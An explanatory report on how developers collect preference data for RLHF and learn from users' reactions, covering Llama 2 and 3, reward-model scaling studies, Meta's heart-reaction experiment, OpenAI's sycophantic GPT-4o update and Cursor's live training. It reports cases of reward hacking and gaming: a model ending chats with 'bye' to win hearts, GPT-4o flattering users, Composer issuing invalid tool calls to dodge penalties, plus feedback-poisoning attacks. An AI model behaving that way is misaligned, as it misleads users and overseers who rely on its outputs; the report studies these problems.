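Each round of training changes what the model writes, so older comparisons increasingly describe responses it no longer gives. Meta's engineers therefore collected comparisons every week, as they describe in *Llama 2* (2023). They gathered their 1.4 million comparisons in 14 stages, by Lambert's count, and trained five successive RLHF versions of the model. Before each round of training, they collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar kinds of response. To make the two responses in a pair less alike, they generated them with different variants of the model and varied the amount of randomness.

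Meta also kept the public comparisons of other models' responses that it had started with, because its engineers saw no harm from them and thought they might help prevent reward hacking. Elsewhere in the process, the third version of the model learned by imitating the best responses from the second version alone, and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this.

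Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This fits Song and colleagues' analysis, which assumes that DPO's comparisons come from the model it starts with. Meta also made the prompts harder as the model improved, to target areas where it lagged.

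Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and argues for it partly by pointing out that successful developers trained in several rounds. Llama 2's progress is weak evidence by itself, because each round added more comparisons as well as newer ones. The reward models were still becoming more accurate as the data grew, so volume could explain some of the improvement.

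### Matching the reward model to the language model

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good reward model works equally well for any language model. They first built a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

In one check of whether high scores on the test predicted useful results, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and each reward model picked the one it rated best. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between test score and the quality of the picks was 0.87.

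The test was a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models that matched the language model produced results similar to DPO's, although their test scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built from a different branch of the Llama family than the language model, even if it scored among the highest on the test. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different collection of prompts from the one used in PPO.

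Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Lambert, who also worked on this study, cites it as evidence for on-policy data, but the evidence is indirect. The first mismatch was in the network the reward model was built from, and the second involved a data set with different prompts and responses. Neither isolates the effect of having the language model write the responses that labellers compare.

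### How over-optimisation depends on the amount of data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports an early experiment on how much data a reward model needs to stay reliable when it is optimised against. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them by treating InstructGPT's reward model as the ground truth and having it label 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels, optimised against them, and tracked how InstructGPT's reward model scored the results.

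Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more data raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

The researchers also found a formula for the true score during reinforcement learning:

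```
true score = d × (a - b × ln d)
```

d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a reflects the early gains, and b reflects how fast over-optimisation erodes them. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the score peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10 and falls to 2.0 when d is 20.

The formula may explain why repeated collection helps. If a developer covers the same distance in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the final score rises by b × d × ln k. In the example, four stages of 5 would give a final score of 10.3 instead of 2.0. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every stage goes as well as the first. The researchers left the prediction for others to test.

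Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran repeated rounds of RLHF in a controlled test environment. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But with some choices of starting model for each round, training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

The 2022 researchers found no simple rule for the effect of data volume. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, based on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so returns diminish quickly. On that curve, going from 100,000 comparisons to about 217,000 produces the same gain as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The drift a developer can safely allow also grows only with the logarithm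 of the number of comparisons.

The pattern held when the researchers made the simulated labels noisy enough to reverse about a third of them. However, they enlarged the data set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. We therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts in this experiment.

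The theory behind the rule suggests that variety matters. In that theory, the upper limit on improvement depends on the number of comparisons multiplied by the share of responses relevant to any given prompt. If only 1% are relevant, 300,000 comparisons have the same limit as 3,000 would if all were relevant.

Both scaling studies used a reward model's scores as the true measure of response quality, so they leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

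### Preferences that no response offers

If a model's responses are all alike, on-policy comparisons can't show that labellers would have preferred something different. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Religious labellers might want an answer that draws on faith. If all the candidates are secular, the data will record only which secular answer they disliked least, and recruiting more religious labellers wouldn't help.

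*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, measured how common this problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses to each prompt.

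Most of the prompts tested one of two differences in values that social scientists had identified in an international survey. The first is between traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, and secular-rational ones. The second is between survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, and self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance. Each prompt had four responses. Two leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

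People's choices varied widely within every country, and differed more within countries than between them. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

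The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer. This happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The researchers excluded those choices because Llama's answer usually leaned the same way as one of the others, which gave that side two of the four options. With those choices included, preferences shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values. So the survey is good evidence that people's preferences vary more than the models' answers do, but it probably overstates how many people the models fail to satisfy.

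Drawing more responses from the same model is an inefficient way to find the missing ones. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four independent responses will include at least one only 15% of the time, and reaching 60% would take 23 responses. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help either, because responses worded differently can still express the same values.

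Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model for four responses at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values". The model could then make each response different from the ones it had already written. Although the instruction didn't name any specific values, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, averaged across models, and the share with at least one survival response from 30% to 53%.

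The researchers also tested whether the change made preferences easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM, the earlier project with participants born in 75 countries, and paired them with three different sets of responses. An AI judge then played the part of a labeller who always chose the response closest to one particular value. The table shows how often a small Llama model trained with DPO on those choices beat the original model at expressing that value, where 50% means no change:

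| Value the judge favoured | Independent responses from one model | Independent responses from 21 models | Deliberately different responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The judge and the prompts stayed the same, so the differences come from the responses the judge compared. Even 21 models produced too little variety for the judge to choose from. Other training methods mostly showed the same pattern, but when the small model received examples in its prompt instead of training, deliberately different responses made it worse at expressing survival values. The same AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these values, but not that people who hold them would prefer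 the result.

These findings are in tension with the advice to collect on-policy data, since the model would rarely give the deliberately different responses by default. But comparisons have to cover the responses a developer might want the model to give as well as those it gives now, so a developer can include both kinds in the same set.

### The Community Alignment data set

Meta's researchers did this when they collected Community Alignment in 2025. In each conversation, the first set of responses had three that were deliberately different and one ordinary one, and later sets had four that were deliberately different. The 3,603 paid labellers, from the same five countries, supplied 233,319 comparisons. Each comparison is a choice of one response from four, so it could yield three pairwise comparisons.

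The researchers told labellers to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. The median labeller made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes individual tastes easier to study. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so other researchers can measure how much people disagree. Labellers explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

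Recruiting a representative group was difficult, even at pay of $28 to $90 an hour. Many people over 55 needed help with the software by video call, and 69% of the Indian labellers were men. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matched target figures for age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but they couldn't also balance it for education.

### Gaps in language and subject

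About 66% of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% of PRISM's and none of Anthropic's 2022 data. Language can affect which values a model expresses. In Hindi, some of the 21 models moved towards traditional and survival values, so a developer who tests only in English could miss this shift. But Community Alignment's labellers had to know some English to read the instructions and explain their choices, so the data set leaves out people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese.

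Comparisons can also leave out subjects. The researchers had a model write Community Alignment's standard prompts and told it to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive subjects. Labellers could raise some of these in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged each resulting set of responses, so the dataset contains little evidence of how people disagree on the subjects where they probably disagree most.

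Llama 2's two reward models show that a reward model can be less accurate on a subject that few of its comparisons cover. Meta trained one mainly on comparisons about helpfulness and the other mainly on comparisons about safety. When labellers had called one response significantly more helpful than the other, the helpfulness model scored that response higher 80.7% of the time, and the safety model only 64.6%. Making helpfulness comparisons just 10% of the safety model's data improved its accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe.

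### Volume, variety and quality

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections of comparisons, separately and together. Training on one collection gave better results for safety and for recognising answers that stayed on topic, while the other gave better results for factual accuracy. Training on both gave the highest average score with every base model they tried, though some of the gain may have come from having more data. In mathematics, the choice of base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat Llama-based ones ten times the size.

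The PRISM experiment is better evidence for variety, because the number of prompts stayed the same and only the responses changed. Quality can matter as much. Skywork's researchers found that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did almost nothing to improve their reward model. But the best balance between quality and quantity depends on the stage of training. Meta rejected millions of examples from outside sources for Llama 2 to imitate, and stopped after collecting 27,540 of its own. It then collected more than 50 times as many comparisons, and its reward models were still improving.

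A developer that already has plenty of comparisons will usually gain more by filling gaps in their coverage than by buying more like those it has. To find the gaps, it could test the reward model separately on each subject and language, and check whether the candidate responses differ in ways that people care about. It also needs to know what people will ask, and real users' prompts are the most direct guide.

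## What can developers learn from their users' reactions?

Users write prompts and also react to the answers, and a developer can store those reactions in a feedback log at very little cost. Some reactions are deliberate, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, while others are by-products of ordinary use, such as asking the same question again.

Most of these reactions aren't comparisons. A thumbs-up records that someone liked one response, but not whether they would have liked a different one more. The developer has to decide what a reaction means before training on it, and most have several possible meanings:

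| Signal | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the answer pleased the user | Few people press either, and they may reward flattery or punish a justified refusal |
| Choice between two responses | Which answer to their own prompt the user prefers | A busy user may pick one at random to get back to work |
| Emoji | Strong liking or warmth | Some subjects attract far more emoji than others, and some emoji just mean goodbye |
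| Edits | Exactly what the user wanted to change | The user may be adapting a good answer to a new purpose, or may leave errors in |
| Retries | The first answer disappointed | The user may simply want more options, such as another name for a cat |
| Follow-up messages | What was wrong, in the user's own words | The message may be a new request, or a complaint that applies only to that user |
| Accepted code | The suggestion was worth keeping | The user may delete it a minute later, or find a bug in it next month |
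| Return visits | The assistant is useful over time | People also return out of habit or dependence, and no single response explains a visit |

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts to train a version of Llama 3.

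The researchers first looked for a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to longer-term satisfaction. To test that link, they checked whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of messages a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

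Next they trained a reward model to predict hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the researchers over-represented those messages in a set of one million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. Collecting that many hearts normally takes about 100 million messages. The researchers treated every response without a heart as a negative example, although many users who didn't react had presumably liked the answer.

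Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose 80% of messages are practical and receive hearts 0.05% of the time, while the other 20% are emotional and receive them 0.3% of the time. The overall rate is 0.1%, but emotional messages receive 60% of the hearts. A reward model can then predict hearts fairly well from the kind of conversation alone, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

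Han and colleagues tested whether reactions to single responses could replace comparisons. They took Anthropic's public comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to whether the labeller had chosen it. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs at picking the better of two responses. But the test was easier than learning from real users' reactions, because good and bad labels were equally likely for every prompt, whereas users are much more likely to give hearts in some conversations than in others.

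A second test is more convincing. The researchers had ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the reward model's average score for each version with the change in hearts when Meta had tried that version on real users. The correlation was 0.95. Since the prompts were the same, the differences in scores must have come from the responses. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the test doesn't show how well the prediction holds once a model is optimised for them.

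Finally, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and another for safety, with a weight of 0.3, both based on expert labellers' comparisons. The versions differed only in the weight on the heart predictor. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
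|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the larger gain, but the smaller one could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user may send many.

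Meta reports the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 points means labellers would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a noticeable loss for 280 more hearts per million messages.

The models trained on heart reactions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most heavily optimised model also began to invite affection with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" People often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The model therefore learned to end conversations early,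 and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye in reply to every message.

The reward model also gave low scores to refusals, even justified ones, because people rarely give them a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They suggested rewarding a predicted heart only when the response also scores well for helpfulness.

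The researchers don't report whether either model trained on heart reactions brought more people back, although a main reason for choosing hearts was that they were linked with return visits. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model, so they may even have brought fewer people back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in a released product. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the problem briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

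OpenAI normally tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them into one update. The April update combined fresher data, changes to memory and better use of user feedback, among others. One addition was a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

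The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees also told them that people who tried the update were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

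OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users quickly complained. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

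In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. For example, suppose a flattering answer gets 1 point less than a frank one from the main reward and 2 points more from the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, the flattering answer still scores 0.4 points lower overall, but at 40% it scores 0.2 points higher.

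We know from OpenAI's accounts that the update was sycophantic, that it included a new thumbs-based reward, and that user tests had favoured it. OpenAI doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would show whether that reward caused the sycophancy. Meta's experiment makes that cause more plausible, because only the weight on user reactions changed there. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late March version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same of "the last couple of" updates. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have contributed to the earlier flattery.

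After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and let some users opt in to early trials. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That won't be easy to measure, since return visits, a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, also favoured the sycophantic version, according to the employees.

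### When people like an answer that harms them

Users usually react to advice before they know how it turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for the effect of this in more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or dictating what to text a partner. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

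The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't really theirs, and these people often said they regretted it. Ratings were above average when people had come to believe something false. This makes sense, because people with a new false belief don't know that something went wrong, unlike those who regret sending a message.

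Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The study therefore can't show that users prefer the harmful version, only that their ratings do little to reveal it. A reward model need not share this weakness to the same degree. The researchers used a standard reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite such behaviour. This neither reduced the behaviour nor increased it much.

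### Follow-up messages

Developers can tell from a thumbs-down that something went wrong, and a follow-up message can show them what it was. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations, one from the site that became Arena and one called WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. They sorted feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, feedback made up more than half of users' later messages, but praise was rare.

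Praise was also a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in the Arena collection many were attempts to get round the model's safety training, where the user praised the model for complying. Rewarding every praised response would therefore reward some of the worst ones.

The researchers concentrated on complaints instead. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn a complaint, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not, and trained two small models to imitate the results. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat:

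| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a detailed request leaves little to guess, so a model trained to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow it less closely. Another possible cause is noise from the software that found the complaints. On the fully labelled conversations, it detected only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

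Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. A Gemini model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it, while a much smaller Qwen model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. When the feedback came from real conversations, the rates were 89% with feedback and 70% without for Gemini, and 53% with feedback and 26% without for Qwen.

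Yet an AI judge often failed to prefer the responses that feedback had improved. The researchers looked at cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. For planted errors, the judge preferred that version 54.6% of the time when Gemini had written the revisions and 80.9% when Qwen had. For real feedback, the figures were only 34% and 54%. Models also tended to judge worst on questions where they couldn't find the error without help. AI judges scored both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so the judges may have missed some real improvements.

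The results for planted errors are more reliable, because the right answer was known and an AI's verdicts on whether an error was fixed agreed well with a person's (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance). For real feedback, agreement was only 0.24. The judge also saw only the original question, so it could reasonably prefer an answer without a change that one user had wanted. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that doesn't mean everyone should get a vegan recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to filter out such cases, and only about 48% of the real feedback passed. They did not train a model on the revisions, so it is unknown whether a better judge would have found gains where Liu and colleagues found losses.

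*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from follow-ups without writing new answers. The model calculates how likely each word of its original answer was, then repeats the calculation with the user's follow-up added to the input. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. Adding the complaint makes the words of the paragraph less likely, and training makes them less likely next time. The method doesn't need a separate complaint detector, but it depends on the model understanding the complaint, and one user's request for a vegan recipe could still affect the answers other people get.

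### Estimating which users are reliable

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. This produces an ordinary comparison, judged by the person who wrote the prompt, but the developer can't easily check that person's judgement. A vendor can add test questions to a contractor's work, whereas a developer can't choose what its users ask or have them label the same pair twice.

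Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from different models, one better than the other. Attentive users should choose the better model's response more often, while careless ones should choose each about half the time. In their formula, μ is the share of choices the better model would win if everyone paid attention, and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1:

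```
P(user chooses the better model) = 1/2 + η × (μ - 1/2)
```

A fully attentive user chooses the better model with probability μ. If μ is 74%, a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 chooses it about 55% of the time. Over 50 choices, the fully attentive user would choose the better model about 37 times, and the less attentive user about 27 times. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until the estimates settle. The developer then trains only on choices by users who seem attentive enough.

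Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. When a simulated user was paying attention, it chose the response that a Skywork reward model scored higher. Otherwise it chose at random. The researchers then used DPO to train a Qwen model on all the choices, on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, or on choices filtered by the users' true attentiveness:

| Source of the two responses | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered by estimate | Win rate, filtered by true attentiveness |
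|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small Qwen models | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen and Llama models of similar size | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| The same Qwen model twice | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The win rates are measured against the model before training. Filtering helped by 4 to 6 points when the two models differed. It did not help when they were the same, because nothing then distinguishes an attentive user from a careless one.

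The simulation shows that the method can find careless users who behave exactly as the formula assumes, but real ones may behave differently. Someone in a hurry might always choose the longer answer and look very attentive if the better model writes more. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's plainer style would look careless. The method also assumes that the better model wins equally often on everyone's prompts. It needs many choices per person, and Arena's voters averaged fewer than three votes each in its early months. The developer also has to keep showing people answers that it expects to be worse.

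An older project, Meta's BlenderBot 3x chatbot, filtered users in a simpler way. Researchers collected 94,428 thumbs reactions from users and 22,928 from crowd workers (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). They removed users whose reactions disagreed too often with a model's predictions, assuming these people were careless or hostile. Like other filters based on disagreement, this one probably also removed some honest users with unusual tastes.

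### Coding tools trained on live use

Programmers react to a coding tool just by using it. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the user's next edit. The user accepts a prediction by pressing the Tab key. By 2025, the feature was handling over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trained Tab on users' decisions to accept or reject its predictions, without a reward model.

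In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, showing it earns 0.15 on average (0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6). At 10%, it loses 0.15. The break-even point is 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when the estimated chance of acceptance is lower. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

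This method needs on-policy data, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could take the next training step. A full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

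In 2026 the company extended the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on its usual tests. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company gives no margins of error, though it has enough users to detect small changes.

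Composer also found two ways to exploit its reward. The engineers had originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

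Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will react when it isn't. This is true of failures that users can see, but a security flaw may not show up until long after the user has accepted the code and the model has been rewarded for it.

Even acceptance can be hard to record correctly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source example of the same kind of training, in which the editor records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who takes longer than that to read a suggestion, or who is interrupted, is recorded as having rejected it.

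### Malicious feedback

If users' reactions change the model, anyone with an account can try to change it for everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could cause lasting changes in a model trained on that feedback. The changes included false facts, plausible but invented financial news, and a tendency to write less secure code. A defence that looks only for unauthorised access would miss these votes, because they were cast with the normal buttons. Earlier, *FDI* (2024) demonstrated attacks on code-generation tools through their feedback channels.

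The result on facts is the most surprising, because developers often think of preference training as a way to adjust a model's style. It is less clear how easily an attack would work on a large commercial product. As with dishonest votes on Arena, the risk is probably greatest on subjects that few other users ask about. Developers can limit votes and detect bots, as Arena does. They can also test each new model for factual errors and insecure code before release, and avoid using votes to settle questions of fact. They can do all of this without proving that a particular user is malicious, which would be hard.

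### Users compared with paid labellers

Users' main advantage over paid labellers is that they know what they wanted. InstructGPT's contractors often had to guess what a customer meant, but a user who asks for a short email to a landlord can tell immediately whether the answer will do. Users also supply current, on-policy data on the prompts people send, including those in subjects and languages for which developers would struggle to hire labellers.

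Users' reactions are much less reliable on whether an answer is true. People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to spot a mistake. Users also have no obligation to check, whereas developers can pay contractors to spend several minutes with a search engine. Skywork's labellers produced much better data when they did this. Flattery can sway both users and paid labellers, but it probably sways labellers less when they are judging answers to someone else's prompts.

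The other weakness is that few users respond. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a developer with a large product still collects plenty of reactions, but they come disproportionately from certain people and certain kinds of conversation, and collecting more of them won't correct that. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users to choose between two responses and record how many decline, which would at least show how much of the user base is missing from the data.

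A cluster of complaints or retries can show a developer where its model is failing, even if the developer doesn't use those reactions directly as a reward. The developer can then pay experts to judge responses to the prompts involved or write rubrics for them. The experts would see the user's complaint and could check whether the user was right.

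## Do large feedback logs give a developer a lasting advantage?

A developer with a popular chatbot can search its feedback log for its model's failures, while a newcomer has no such log. The argument that this advantage lasts is that more users leave more feedback, the developer uses it to build a better model, and the better model attracts more users. Staheli (2026) described a version of this loop to a US congressional commission. In this version, Chinese companies release open models that are cheap to run and adapt, which makes it easier for factories and warehouses to adopt them. The resulting sensor readings, error logs and operator feedback can then help train later models.

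Any step in the loop could be weak. Even if every step works, the advantage lasts only if rivals can't get equally good results another way. Meta's experiment with heart reactions and Cursor's live training are good evidence that feedback can move a model toward what its developer rewards. But neither company compared itself with a rival that had no log, so their results don't show that logs stop rivals from catching up.

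### How much use does a developer need?

In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues trained their heart predictor on 100,000 hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. A chatbot that sends 100 million messages a day collects them in a day. One that sends 100,000 a day needs almost three years, and by then its developer will probably have replaced the model that users were reacting to.

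But a rival could buy 100,000 human judgements instead of collecting hearts. At the $0.10–0.70 per comparison that Skywork's researchers gave for trained labellers, 100,000 comparisons would cost between $10,000 and $70,000. Each would also be better evidence than a heart of which answer suits a prompt. The number of judgements is therefore not much of a barrier. A rival would find it harder to buy judgements from the people who asked the questions, or to find out what people are asking this month.

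The prompts in a log may be more valuable than users' reactions. Suppose one message in 100,000 is about a rare tax rule. A log of 100 million messages would contain 1,000 of these, but at Meta's average rate only about one would have a heart reaction. The developer can't learn much from one heart, but it can send the 1,000 prompts to tax experts.

A large user base also allows live tests, in which different users get different versions of a model. Suppose a new version raises the share of messages with a heart by 5%, from 0.1% to 0.105%. A developer needs about 6.4 million messages from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tests of more common events need less data. If users accept 30% of a coding tool's suggestions, its developer can detect a 5% rise, to 31.5%, with about 15,000 suggestions from each version. So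 a small company with a coding tool can run tests that a small chatbot company can't.

### Does more feedback keep helping?

Extra comparisons improve a model less as a log grows. The 2026 scaling study with simulated labels covered up to 300,000 comparisons. If its curve continues beyond that, a developer with 10 million comparisons could improve its model only about 18% more than one with 100,000. This estimate assumes that the larger set isn't also more varied.

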